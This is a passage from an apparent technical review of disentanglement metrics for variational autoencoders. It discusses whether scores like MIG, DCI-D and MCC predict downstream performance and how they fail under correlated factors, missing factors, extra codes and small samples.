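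Many comparisons between unsupervised methods also rely on labels, though less visibly. Locatello and colleagues warned in 2018 that tuning by labelled scores can substantially bias a study, but recent papers still do it. *L-VAE* chooses every method's settings by the highest BetaVAE score, and acknowledges that any such choice introduces a strong bias towards the chosen measure. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) calls its procedure "oracle validation". On its synthetic data, it tunes β-VAE and FactorVAE by MIG, but its causal models by the mutual information between matched codes and factors. A results table using either score would favour the methods tuned for it.

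The paper defends the procedure as a way to compare what methods can achieve, rather than how well one can choose among their runs. That comparison is reasonable, but it is of limited use to someone who has to choose a run without labels. The paper also describes selection without labels as a significant open problem, as *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) did when it proposed another label-free ranking for VAEs.

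The 2026 theorems may eventually help. Simon and colleagues' condition is that different factors change the picture in perpendicular directions. One could check this without labels or a second run by calculating the directions from a trained decoder. But a decoder can pass this check and still be wrong if the real factors do not act in perpendicular directions, and one cannot tell whether they do from unlabelled pictures alone.

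## Whether a higher score predicts better performance on a task

A score that predicts how well a representation works on other tasks is useful even when other scores disagree with it, and agreement between scores hardly matters if none of them predicts that performance.

### Predicting the factors from the codes

In the 2018 study, Locatello and colleagues used a simple task, recovering the factors from each trained model's codes. They trained classifiers to do this, using logistic regression or gradient boosted trees. On dSprites and its variants, every score except Modularity correlated with the classifiers' accuracy. The correlation held to some degree on Shapes3D but was weaker or absent on data sets such as Cars3D.

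They were not sure that disentanglement caused the higher accuracy, because some of the scores may partly measure explicitness. Suppose a network for the apples stores size in one code and doesn't store colour. A classifier gets size right every time and colour half the time, so its average accuracy is 0.75, compared with 1 for the Separate network. MIG falls from 1 to 0.5 and SAP from 0.5 to 0.25, because the gap for colour is now 0. But the one code the network uses still depends only on size, so the factors are no more mixed than before. Over many models, MIG and SAP could correlate with accuracy because all three fall when a network loses information.

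DCI-D is still 1 in this example, but it has a different connection to the task because its matrix is computed from boosted trees, which are also one of the two classifier types used to measure accuracy. Trees split the data on one code at a time, so they learn most easily when a single code holds the factor.

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentangled representations need fewer labels. They defined a model's efficiency as its average accuracy with 100 labelled examples divided by that with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores were not reliably more efficient.

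This ratio can be misleading, as two invented representations show:

| Representation | Accuracy with 100 examples | Accuracy with 10,000 examples | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

B is more efficient, but A is more accurate at both sample sizes. A network that retains no information about its input has an efficiency of about 1, because guessing is equally inaccurate with any number of examples. The 2018 result therefore doesn't rule out that disentangled representations give higher accuracy when labels are scarce. Locatello and colleagues also advise caution because their models did not reliably produce disentangled representations.

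### Visual puzzles

Van Steenkiste, Locatello and colleagues used a harder task in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* Their puzzles resemble Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common type of intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. One, two or three factors stay constant along each row, so all the objects in a row might have the same colour. The solver must identify these factors and choose the missing picture from six candidates.

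They trained 360 encoders, running each of the six methods from the 2018 study at six strengths with five seeds on each of two data sets, Shapes3D and a modified dSprites. For each encoder, they then trained ten networks to solve the puzzles from its codes, 3,600 in total.

During the first 20,000 training steps, the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores correlated strongly with accuracy on the puzzles. DCI-D correlated slightly less, and MIG and SAP only weakly. After 100,000 steps, none of these scores correlated strongly with accuracy. Van Steenkiste and colleagues describe the early phase as the few-sample regime, but each step used 32 new puzzles, so 20,000 steps used 640,000 puzzles.

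They suggest that the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores did best because both measure what happens to the codes when one factor stays fixed, and the puzzles require a similar comparison between pictures. They also note that the most successful scores mainly measure modularity.

Explicitness is a less likely explanation here than in 2018. Most of the encoders reconstructed their pictures well, so they had kept most of the information. The FactorVAE score also predicted early accuracy much better than reconstruction error did, though reconstruction error later became the better predictor. Among the half of the puzzle-solving models with the best final results, the FactorVAE score still correlated strongly with early accuracy, so failed models alone don't explain the correlation.

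In their 2020 study, Locatello and colleagues repeated the test on Shapes3D with encoders trained on pairs of images. Encoders with a lower reconstruction loss did better on the puzzles, but again only when there were few training examples. This supports using the loss to choose among such encoders, although it doesn't directly test a disentanglement score.

### Fairness when nobody knows the sensitive factor

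*On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Abbati and colleagues, 2019) studied prediction when nobody has recorded the sensitive factor. For example, a bank cannot delete the code for gender before a loan decision if it doesn't know which code that is. The researchers trained more than 90,000 gradient boosted tree predictors on the codes from the 12,600 models of the 2018 study. They used each factor as the prediction target, with every other factor in turn as the sensitive one.

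They called a predictor fair if its predictions had the same distribution for every value of the sensitive factor. Their unfairness measure is the average total variation distance between the distribution of all predictions and the distribution of predictions for each value of the sensitive factor.

Predictions can be unfair even if the target and the sensitive factor are independent. Suppose a network for the apples has one active code, equal to size + colour, where large and red count as 1 and small and green as 0. An apple with code 0 is small, and one with code 2 is large. An apple with code 1 could be small and red or large and green, so a predictor of size can only pick at random. It then predicts that 25% of the green apples and 75% of the red ones are large, although half the apples of each colour are large. Both shares differ by 25 percentage points from the 50% predicted for all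 apples, so the unfairness is 0.25.

In the experiments, unfairness reached 15–25% on five of the seven data sets. Higher scores on every metric except Modularity correlated consistently with lower unfairness. DCI-D had the strongest correlation, followed by MIG, the BetaVAE score, the FactorVAE score and SAP.

Several disentanglement scores correlate with accuracy, and this alone could make them correlate with fairness, because a predictor that is always right is fair if the target is independent of the sensitive factor. Locatello and colleagues therefore compared each model with the five models closest to it in accuracy. They subtracted those five models' average disentanglement score and average unfairness from the model's own values, then correlated the differences.

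The correlations weakened, but most remained. Apart from Modularity, the exceptions were the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores on Shapes3D, and MIG, DCI-D and SAP on SmallNORB. DCI-D therefore correlates with fairness beyond its connection with accuracy on most of the data sets, but not all.

Someone choosing a fair model may not need a disentanglement score. When the researchers picked the most accurate predictor from a group of models with the same seed, it was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time. Accuracy requires labels only for the target, whereas DCI-D requires them for every factor. However, the target and the sensitive factor were always independent in these tests. Income and gender, for example, are not independent, so a perfectly accurate predictor of income would give different results for men and women.

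### Cubes in colours the predictor has not seen

Disentangled representations should also help a predictor work in conditions that were absent from its training data. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, using a million simulated images of a robot finger and a cube. The images are larger and more detailed than those in older data sets, and the finger can hide part of the cube. The seven factors are partly dependent because the finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor. The researchers also took 1,809 photographs of the real robot.

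They trained 1,080 β-VAEs, half of them on pairs of pictures that differed in one factor and half without such pairs. Only training on pairs produced highly disentangled models. They then trained predictors to recover the other factors, such as the cube's position, from pictures with certain cube colours, and tested them on other pictures:

| Test pictures | Had the encoder seen similar pictures? | Relation between disentanglement and lower error |
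|---|---|---|
| cubes in colours new to the predictor | yes | strong for trees, mild for neural networks |
| cubes in colours new to both | no | weaker, but still present for trees |
| photographs of the real robot | no | minor at best |

They found only DCI-D and MIG useful on these data. SAP and the Modularity score did not capture disentanglement well, and the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores were hard to compute because the data set doesn't contain every combination of factor values.

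The apple example shows why the kind of predictor matters. Suppose a predictor learns to recognise size from green apples only, and the codes are size + colour and size − colour. Small green apples then have the codes (0, 0) and large ones (1, 1), so a tree can separate them by splitting either code at 0.5. Small red apples have the codes (1, −1) and large ones (2, 0). A split on the first code classifies them all as large, and a split on the second classifies them all as small, so either tree is wrong for half of the red apples if the two sizes are equally common. A linear classifier that adds the two codes gets 0 for every small apple and 2 for every large one, so it also works on red apples. The tree works on them too if it uses the Separate network's codes, because it can learn size from the size code alone.

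Dittadi and colleagues explain the stronger result for trees in the same way. Neural networks can separate mixed factors more easily than trees can, so they gain less from having the factors separated in advance.

Separate codes are of little help if the encoder calculates the wrong values for them. When the encoder itself had to process unfamiliar pictures, adding noise to its training images helped significantly. With this noise, predictors located the cube in the real photographs with an average error below 5% on each axis.

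### Drawing and recognising new combinations

A person who has seen blue squares, blue circles and yellow squares can recognise a yellow circle. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested whether disentanglement gives VAEs this ability. They left certain pictures out of training and asked the trained models to reconstruct them. On dSprites the conditions were:

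| Left out of training | Result |
|---|---|
| ellipses in one corner, at certain sizes and rotations | models succeeded |
| all squares in the right half of the picture | models failed |
| everything in the right half of the picture | models failed |

The second condition, which is the most informative, removes every picture of a square on the right, one-sixth of the total. The models still see squares on the left and other shapes on the right, so a model that combined shape with position should be able to draw a square on the right. Highly disentangled models usually drew a different shape that they had seen there, while entangled ones tended to draw a blob in the correct place. On Shapes3D, the models also failed to draw a combination of colour and shape they had not seen.

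Montero and colleagues found that the degree of disentanglement, measured with a version of the DCI metric, did not correlate with success at generating combinations of factor values missing from the training data. They compared only a VAE, β-VAE and FactorVAE at a few regularization strengths, with three seeds each. However, they also trained a decoder directly on the true factor values, which are a perfectly disentangled representation, and it could not generate the missing combinations either.

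Mahon and colleagues object that this experiment mainly tests the decoder, and that pixel error is a poor measure of picture quality. In the first version of their paper, from 2023, they tested the encoder instead. They removed every picture with a particular combination of shape and size, trained a model on the rest, and then trained a small neural network to predict shape and size from the model's codes. They tested it only on pictures with the missing combination.

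The results on Shapes3D include PartedVAE, which can use some labels, and MTD, which uses them throughout. The figures are percentages adjusted for chance, so 0 means no better than guessing:

| Method | Shape, ordinary test | Shape, new combination | Shape and size, new combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 96.3 | 33.0 | 14.8 |
| β-TCVAE | 96.5 | 29.4 | 17.7 |
| FactorVAE | 89.5 | 0.9 | 6.4 |
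| PartedVAE without labels | 93.5 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| PartedVAE with some labels | 76.7 | 0.0 | 30.3 |
| MTD | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(The last column can exceed the one before it because guessing both properties correctly is less likely than guessing one.)

On dSprites and MPI3D, no method got both properties right much more often than chance. The small network could have caused part of the failure, since it may have learned from the training pictures that the missing combination never occurs. Mahon and colleagues tried a linear classifier to rule this out, and it did even worse. This check isn't decisive, because linear classifiers were much less accurate overall. For β-VAE on dSprites, they were right 46% of the time across all factors, compared with 89% for the small neural networks.

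Unlike Montero and colleagues, they found that the scores did correlate with performance. On Shapes3D, the ordinary (Pearson) correlations with accuracy on new combinations were:

| Score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| DCI completeness | 0.82 |
| MIG | 0.80 |
| DCI informativeness | 0.74 |
| SAP | 0.73 |
| IRS | 0.67 |
| DCI-D | 0.47 |

Their new score, based on their one-to-one matching of factors to codes, reached 0.85. It measures how accurately each factor can be predicted from its matched code alone. The comparison slightly favours this score because the task is also to predict shape and size from codes.

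Over all three data sets, the new score had a correlation of 0.85, while the others ranged from 0.11 for IRS to 0.57 for MIG. These figures are harder to interpret than those for Shapes3D alone because accuracy was near zero on the other two data sets, so a score could correlate with accuracy just by being higher on Shapes3D. The Shapes3D figures avoid this problem but cover only six methods, so one unusual method could change them considerably. The final version of the paper, from 2024, says that performance correlated with most scores "to varying degrees".

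The two studies disagree about the correlation, but in both, models with separated factors failed on many new combinations. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) describes similar results from Schott and colleagues, who tested 17 approaches and found moderate success on simple artificial pictures but much worse performance on realistic ones.

Later work looks for an explanation in the rest of the network. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) tested Slot Attention, a model that divides a picture into objects. The model succeeded with new combinations of shape and colour on Shapes3D, where disentangled VAEs had failed badly, but it failed with new combinations of shape and rotation on dSprites. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) attributes such failures to the later layers, which can mix the factors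 again even when their input separates them perfectly. This would explain why Montero and colleagues' decoder failed when given the true factor values. A disentanglement score measures only the codes, so it cannot detect this problem.

The theory is also unfinished. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) states that disentangled representations support compositional generalization, but that it was unclear when they are sufficient for it. In August 2026, *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* still described the relationship as unclear.

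### Which score predicts which benefit

| Benefit | Scores that tracked it best | What used the codes |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy in predicting factors, on dSprites variants | all except Modularity | logistic regression and trees |
| higher efficiency in predicting factors | none reliably | mainly trees |
| solving puzzles after less training | BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores | neural networks |
| fairer predictions | DCI-D, then MIG | trees |
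| predictions for new cube colours | DCI-D and MIG | trees, and less clearly neural networks |
| drawing new combinations | none (only a DCI score tested) | decoders |
| recognising new combinations, on Shapes3D | DCI completeness and MIG, apart from Mahon and colleagues' own score | neural networks |

DCI-D has the best record of predicting performance when a set of trees uses the codes. It did less well than the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores on the puzzles, and it was the worst of the established scores at predicting which models would recognise new combinations on Shapes3D. In both tests, neural networks used the codes. One would expect this pattern from a score that uses trees to decide which codes matter, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

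A high DCI-D is therefore reasonable evidence that tree-based models will work well on the codes, if the encoder was trained on similar pictures. For a neural network with plenty of training data, none of the scores reliably predicts performance. Dittadi and colleagues ran the only test on real photographs and found at most a minor relation between disentanglement and performance.

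## Scores tested on correlated factors and oversized representations

In dSprites and the other standard data sets, every factor varies independently. A heart on the left of a dSprites image, for example, is as likely to be large as one on the right. Factors in real data are seldom independent. Tall people usually have longer feet, and a trained network may store height and foot length in one code for overall size. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) tested how the six methods of the 2018 study behave when two factors are correlated, and whether the usual scores reveal that behavior.

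### Training on two correlated factors

They scaled two factors to run from 0 to 1 and drew training pictures with a probability proportional to exp(−(a − b)²/(2σ²)), where a and b are the two factors' values, so pictures with similar values were more common. The other factors stayed independent. A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. For continuous factors, the three values of σ they used (0.2, 0.4 and 0.7) give correlation coefficients of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16.

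They trained 180 models without labels on each version of each data set, one for each combination of six methods, six strengths and five seeds. Three data sets had four versions, including an uncorrelated one, and two others had only the two most strongly correlated versions, so there were 2,880 of these models. They trained another 1,380 on paired pictures, bringing the total to 4,260.

To measure whether two factors shared codes, they used the network of weighted links from the 2020 study. A pair's entanglement score is the highest threshold at which a shared code still connects the two factors. The averages for the correlated pairs were:

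| σ | Shapes3D: size and viewing angle | dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | MPI3D: two arm movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| no correlation | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The typical score for the other pairs of factors was about 0.09 on Shapes3D, 0.13 on dSprites and 0.16 on MPI3D, whatever the value of σ. The correlated pair was therefore much more entangled than the rest on Shapes3D, but only slightly more on the other two data sets. All six methods had this problem. On Shapes3D, the pair's score rose from 0.05 without correlation to 0.41 under the strongest correlation for β-TCVAE, which penalises dependence among the codes, and from 0.11 to 0.32 for AnnealedVAE, which has no such penalty.

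When two factors were strongly correlated, the models typically used one code to change both together and another to change them in opposite directions. Träuble and colleagues prove that a model can fit the data perfectly only if its codes mix the correlated factors in some such way. A VAE assumes that its codes are independent. If one code held height and another held foot length, the decoder would draw tall people with tiny feet far too often. Codes for overall size and for the difference between the two factors can be independent, so they fit the data better. In Theorem 1, the disentangled description is one of many that fit equally well, but when the factors are correlated, the disentangled description fits worse than an entangled one.

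A network may need to store correlated factors separately, even though they occur together, because the correlation may be specific to the training data. It could differ in another age group, for example. A fair decision may also require separating a sensitive factor from the others. In these experiments, predictions of one correlated factor became less fair with respect to the other as the correlation grew.

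### Why the overall scores showed no trend

The usual scores, calculated over all the factors, showed no clear trend with the strength of the correlation, whether Träuble and colleagues scored the models on correlated or uncorrelated pictures. Among the 180 models on Shapes3D with σ = 0.2, even the one with the highest DCI-D mixed size and viewing angle in two of its codes.

Träuble and colleagues blame this partly on averaging. Suppose a network stores four of the six Shapes3D factors each in a code of its own, and two more codes share the remaining two factors equally. Each shared code scores 1 − log₆ 2 = 0.61, but DCI-D averages over all six codes and is still 0.87. If we score only the two mixed factors, it is 0. When they restricted the scores to the correlated pair in their experiment, only DCI-D clearly tracked the entanglement. The other scores showed a weak trend or none.

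MIG probably failed because, as the Merged apple network showed, it doesn't check whether two factors have the same best code. If two normally distributed factors have a correlation of 0.77, their sum shares 1.56 bits of mutual information with each factor, while their difference shares only 0.09 bits. The gap MIG measures is therefore large for both factors.

The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores tolerate many mixed codes, as the earlier hand-built tests showed.

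These results cast doubt on an earlier and much smaller test. The paper that introduced β-TCVAE trained the model on pictures of faces with correlated factors and concluded from MIG that it could disentangle those factors. The paper did not examine in detail how the codes related to the factors, so its models could have had the same hidden mixture.

### Labels, pairs and a remedy without either

A few labels can reduce entanglement in a trained model. Träuble and colleagues found the two codes that mattered most for the correlated factors, fitted a linear regression from these codes to the factors, and replaced the codes with the regression's predictions. With 100 labelled pictures, the entanglement score on Shapes3D fell from 0.38 to 0.17 for σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 for σ = 0.4. Using 10,000 labels hardly lowered the scores further.

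The repair works only if the mixture is confined to two codes that encode nothing else and the factors have a natural order, which colour lacks. For object colour and size, a small neural network trained on 1,000 labels lowered the score from 0.30 to 0.16. But the labelled pictures came from data without the correlation, and someone with only correlated data might not have such pictures.

Träuble and colleagues trained Ada-GVAE, which estimates which factors two pictures share, on pairs that differed in exactly one factor. DCI-D was much higher than without pairs, and often perfect, at every strength of correlation. The pairs came from the correlated data, so when a correlated factor changed, it usually changed only a little, but even a small change gives the model evidence that the factor can change alone.

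Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, repeated the correlated training on Shapes3D with σ = 0.4 and also found that VAEs failed to separate the two correlated factors. Their remedy searches for linear combinations of a trained network's codes such that each combination responds to different pixels, and it needs no labels or paired images. They prove that this recovers even dependent factors if each factor changes its own part of the picture and the encoder is unaffected by all other changes.

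Leemann and colleagues tried three pairs of correlated factors with each of four kinds of VAE. In 11 of the 12 cases, the remedy raised the DCI score, by up to 29% (from 0.50 to 0.64 for a β-VAE). In the twelfth, the score fell from 0.71 to 0.56. Linear ICA, which assumes independent factors, often made the codes worse. The researchers also note that a large improvement can change the score only slightly, because the score averages over all six factors.

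### Built codes with known answers

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics on codes calculated from the factors with formulas, as Carbonneau and colleagues had done for independent factors. It varied the correlation between factors, the number of codes and the number of samples.

They focused on DCI-D and two metrics from the identifiability literature. Of the 62 papers they reviewed on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning (which looks for factors that may cause one another), 25 used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), nine used R² and two used DCI.

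MCC matches each factor to a different code and averages the absolute correlations of the matched pairs:

MCC = (1/K) × the largest possible Σₖ |correlation of factor k with its matched code|

The maximum is over all one-to-one matchings. The correlation can be Pearson's, which measures how well a straight line fits, or Spearman's, which uses only the ranks.

R² is the share of a factor's variance that a regression on all the codes explains, averaged over the factors. Joshi and colleagues define it with a linear regression, although one of their derivations assumes a nonlinear regression. They calculate it on held-out data.

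The sum-and-difference codes show how the two metrics differ. If the factors are independent and have equal variances, each code has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each factor, so MCC is 0.71. R² is 1 because a linear regression can recover both factors exactly. R² measures explicitness, while MCC is closer to measuring whether each factor has its own code.

### Correlation raises the MCC of mixed codes

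In the first test, the codes were a fixed linear mixture of all the factors, and only the correlation between the factors changed. MCC rose with the correlation and reached 0.97, although a disentanglement metric should give such codes the same low score throughout.

The derivation needs only two factors with equal variances and a correlation of ρ. Let the codes be v₁ + εv₂ and εv₁ + v₂, with ε between 0 and 1. The covariance of v₁ with the first code is 1 + ερ, and the variance of that code is 1 + ε² + 2ερ. The best matching pairs each factor with the code in which it has the larger weight, so

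MCC = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

For ε = 0.9, where each code is nearly an equal mixture, this gives:

| Correlation between the factors | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |

This happens because any mixture of two nearly identical factors is also nearly identical to both. As the correlation becomes more negative, the MCC first falls, to 0.44 at ρ = −0.9, and then rises towards 1 again.

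DCI-D did distinguish mixed codes from clean ones, but it was near zero for mixed codes of every kind. Joshi and colleagues count this as a false negative because a linear regression could still recover all the factors. The low score is appropriate if the goal is separate codes, but R² is the better measure if only linear recovery matters. The condition number of the mixing matrix, which they use to measure the degree of mixing, is also of little help here because it has its lowest value, 1, for any rotation, even one that mixes the factors thoroughly.

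Correlation can also lower the score of a perfect representation. Suppose 90% of the large apples are red and 90% of the small ones are green. The Separate network still has one code for size and one for colour, but its size code now carries 0.53 bits of information about colour. MIG falls from 1 to 0.47, and the Modularity score from 1 to 0.72. In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, the MIG of perfect codes fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99.

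### Missing factors

In the second test, the codes exactly copied some of ten independent factors and omitted the rest. MCC scores only the matched pairs, so it stayed at 1.0 even when nine of the ten factors were missing. R² was proportional to the number of factors kept.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of DCI-D. According to its opening figure and a proof, the score remains perfect, but the captions of the detailed results describe a steady decline. Both can be right, depending on how the program scales the importances in the factor-code matrix. The proof assumes that a missing factor has importances near zero, so the factor drops out of the weighted average. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022), an extension of DCI, instead defines the importances so that they add up to 1 for every factor. If a program applies this scaling to a factor that no code can predict, it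 spreads a total importance of 1 over codes unrelated to that factor.

If it spreads them evenly, the four measures compare as follows:

| Factors kept, out of ten | MCC | R² | DCI-D, unscaled | DCI-D, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

The scaled version would produce the decline described in the captions. It gives a useful warning, but for the wrong reason, because the remaining codes are perfectly modular. A paper that reports DCI-D should therefore say how it scaled the importances.

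A representation can omit a factor without losing information if the other factors determine it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electric circuit, in which temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage. A network that stores only temperature and current therefore keeps the information about all four quantities.

DCI-D and R² handled the simple version of this case well, staying near 1 when one factor was the cube of another and the redundant factor was dropped from the codes. When a factor depended jointly on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, every metric gave a lower score after that factor was dropped, even though no information was lost. DCI-D also gave a slightly low score to codes that stored a factor and its cube separately, because each of the two codes predicts both factors.

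### More codes than factors

The third test covered representations with up to ten times as many codes as factors. Simple copies of the factors, each multiplied by a constant, caused no trouble for MCC, DCI-D or R². Other arrangements did:

| How the extra codes store five factors | Effect of adding codes |
|---|---|
| every code is a linear mixture of all the factors | DCI-D rises from about 0.42 to 0.80 |
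| several codes share one factor, like a sine and a cosine | MCC falls from about 0.85 to 0.65 |
| curved functions of single factors, plus curved mixtures | R² collapses |

The first row is a false positive, since none of the codes represents a single factor. Chance probably explains most of the high score. If the codes are random mixtures of five independent factors, the best code for a given factor typically has a correlation of about 0.7 with it when there are five codes, and 0.9 when there are 50. The trees behind DCI-D can rely on the best code for each factor, which leaves the other 45 with little weight in the average. These chance correlations also raise MCC.

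The second row shows a false negative if we care about modularity, because each code still depends on one factor. DCI-D stayed near 1 in that case. The third row contradicts the caption of the paper's opening figure, which calls R² robust to extra codes. The detailed results and the summary table both show that R² is not robust to them.

Real pictures can produce the same false positive as the first row. Eastwood and colleagues calculated DCI scores for photographs of the robotic arm in MPI3D, using different predictors to fill the factor-code matrix:

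| Representation | DCI-D, neural network | DCI-D, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| true factor values with slight noise | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| true factor values, evenly mixed | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| β-VAE with ten codes | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.84 |

With a random forest, raw pixels get a much higher DCI-D score than the codes of a β-VAE. The forest can use a few pixels that each predict one factor, such as a corner pixel for the background colour, and DCI-D gives little weight to the thousands of others. Comparing a representation of ten codes with one of several thousand by DCI-D alone could easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

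### Random codes and too few samples

In the last test, Joshi and colleagues replaced the codes with random numbers unrelated to the factors, so every metric should have been close to 0. But MCC was 0.83 when there were half as many codes as samples and one code per factor. R² stayed near 0 throughout, and DCI-D rose moderately when samples were scarce.

The cause is that MCC picks the best match from many chance correlations:

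1. The true correlation between a random code and a factor is 0. An estimate from n samples scatters around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n.
2. Each factor can choose among m codes. The largest of m such estimates, ignoring the sign, is about √(2 ln m / n).
3. If there are many more codes than factors, each factor still has nearly m codes to choose from after the others have taken theirs. The average over the factors is therefore also about √(2 ln m / n), however many factors there are.

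Joshi and colleagues compare this formula with their results for one code per factor:

| Codes divided by samples | Formula | Observed MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | about 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | about 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.68 | about 0.95 |

The middle column gives values for ten codes and 100, 50, 20 and 10 samples. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap between the columns to approximations that are poor for small numbers, but this is probably not the whole reason. With 20 samples, a chance correlation has a standard deviation of 0.23, and the best matching of ten random codes to ten factors should average about 0.4. An average near 0.83 would be expected with about four samples. For DCI and R², the researchers held out a fifth of the data for testing, which is four of the 20 samples. They may have calculated MCC on that part alone.

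They also conclude that the ratio of codes to samples governs the false positives, and advise against trusting MCC when there is more than one code for every ten samples. Their own formula does not support this as a general rule, because it depends on the two numbers separately:

| Codes | Samples | Ratio | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.37 |

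With 2,000 samples, an MCC of 0.83 for 1,000 codes could not be due to chance. A safer piece of their advice is to calculate the metric on random codes of the same size, with the same number of samples, and report the result next to the real score.

### What the newer metrics were meant to fix

**DCI-ES**, by Eastwood and colleagues, adds two measures to the three in DCI. Size (S) is the number of factors divided by the number of codes, so a low S means the representation is oversized. Explicitness (E) measures how simple a predictor can be and still recover the factors. To calculate it, they train predictors of increasing complexity and plot error against complexity. E is 1 if the simplest predictor does as well as the best, and 0 if the error falls in a straight line from the level of guessing to zero.

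With neural networks as predictors, the evenly mixed factor values have a DCI-D of only 0.13 but an E of 1.0, because a linear predictor recovers every factor. The β-VAE separates the factors better, with a DCI-D of 0.46, but they are harder to read from its representation, and its E is 0.74. These scores depend on the predictor, however. With random forests, the E of the mixed values is only 0.72.

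Across 30 trained representations, E correlated at 0.96 with linear predictors' performance on 14 tasks, while DCI-D correlated much more weakly. The tasks favoured E because they required predicting weighted sums of the factors or whether a factor was above its median. Joshi and colleagues did not test DCI-ES.

**InfoMEC.** DCI's dependence on its tree settings gets worse as the number of codes grows. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) therefore proposes three information-based scores: InfoM for modularity, InfoE for explicitness and InfoC for compactness. InfoM and InfoC need no trained predictor. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) explains that InfoM divides each code's largest normalised mutual information with any factor by the sum of its values across all factors, then averages this ratio over the codes.

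This removes the trees but not the problem of correlated factors. When the apples are mostly large and red or small and green, each code of the Separate network has a ratio of 1/(1 + 0.53) = 0.65, although the codes are perfect. Joshi and colleagues could not compute InfoM with 50 samples, and in their tests the information-based metrics gave random codes scores clearly above 0.

**T-MEX**, from *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), is designed for factors that cause one another. For each code and factor, a statistical test checks whether the code still carries information about the factor once all the other factors are known. In the apple example, the colour code carries no further information about size once the colour is known, so the correlation doesn't worsen the score. T-MEX is the number of test results that differ from the expected pattern. Lower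 is better, but even a perfect representation has an occasional mismatch because the tests are sometimes wrong.

In a simulation, Yao and colleagues compared three versions of a code that should hold only the first of three factors. R² here measures how well that one code predicts each factor:

| Code | T-MEX | R², first factor | R², second factor | R², third factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
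| poorly trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The well-trained code predicts the other two factors fairly well only because they are correlated with the first. T-MEX correctly ranks this code as less contaminated by those two factors than the deliberately mixed code, while R² suggests the opposite.

Yao and colleagues also used videos of ants to estimate how exposure to a chemical affects grooming. They trained 2,400 models to recognise grooming and kept those with an accuracy above 80%. Models without a mismatch gave less biased estimates of the effect than models with one (p = 0.0047).

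Joshi and colleagues report T-MEX on a scale where 1 is best. Perfect codes stayed near 1 at every correlation, as Yao and colleagues intended. But T-MEX failed the test with missing factors. It also failed with extra codes, according to the summary table, although it was more robust there than the information-based metrics. It could not be computed on small samples. Because each of its tests gives only a yes or no, T-MEX doesn't distinguish a faint trace of a second factor from an equal mixture, and with enough data even a faint trace will count.

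### Choosing a metric for the data at hand

Tests on constructed codes show what a metric can get wrong, but not how often those errors occur with trained networks. The networks of Träuble and colleagues learned codes much like a sum and a difference, so the mixed codes in the first test are realistic. It is less clear whether any network learns 50 random mixtures of five factors. Joshi and colleagues also left out discrete factors and encoders that add noise, and they studied only linear correlations, with the same value for every pair of factors. With ten factors, that shared correlation can't be lower than −0.11, so their larger tests provide little evidence about negative correlations.

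With these limits in mind, the results suggest the following choices:

| Data | Question | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| independent factors, one code for each | Does each factor have its own code? | MCC or DCI-D, with R² to reveal missing factors |
| correlated factors | Can a linear predictor recover them? | R² |
| correlated factors | Are they in separate codes? | DCI-D on the correlated factors alone, or T-MEX with a large sample |
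| many more codes than factors | Are the factors in separate codes? | several metrics, compared with a model that has as many codes as factors |
| few samples | any | the same metric on random codes first |

The results in the first row also depend on sample size. In the tests with five factors, MCC was stable with about 100 or more samples in most settings, while DCI-D needed at least 500.

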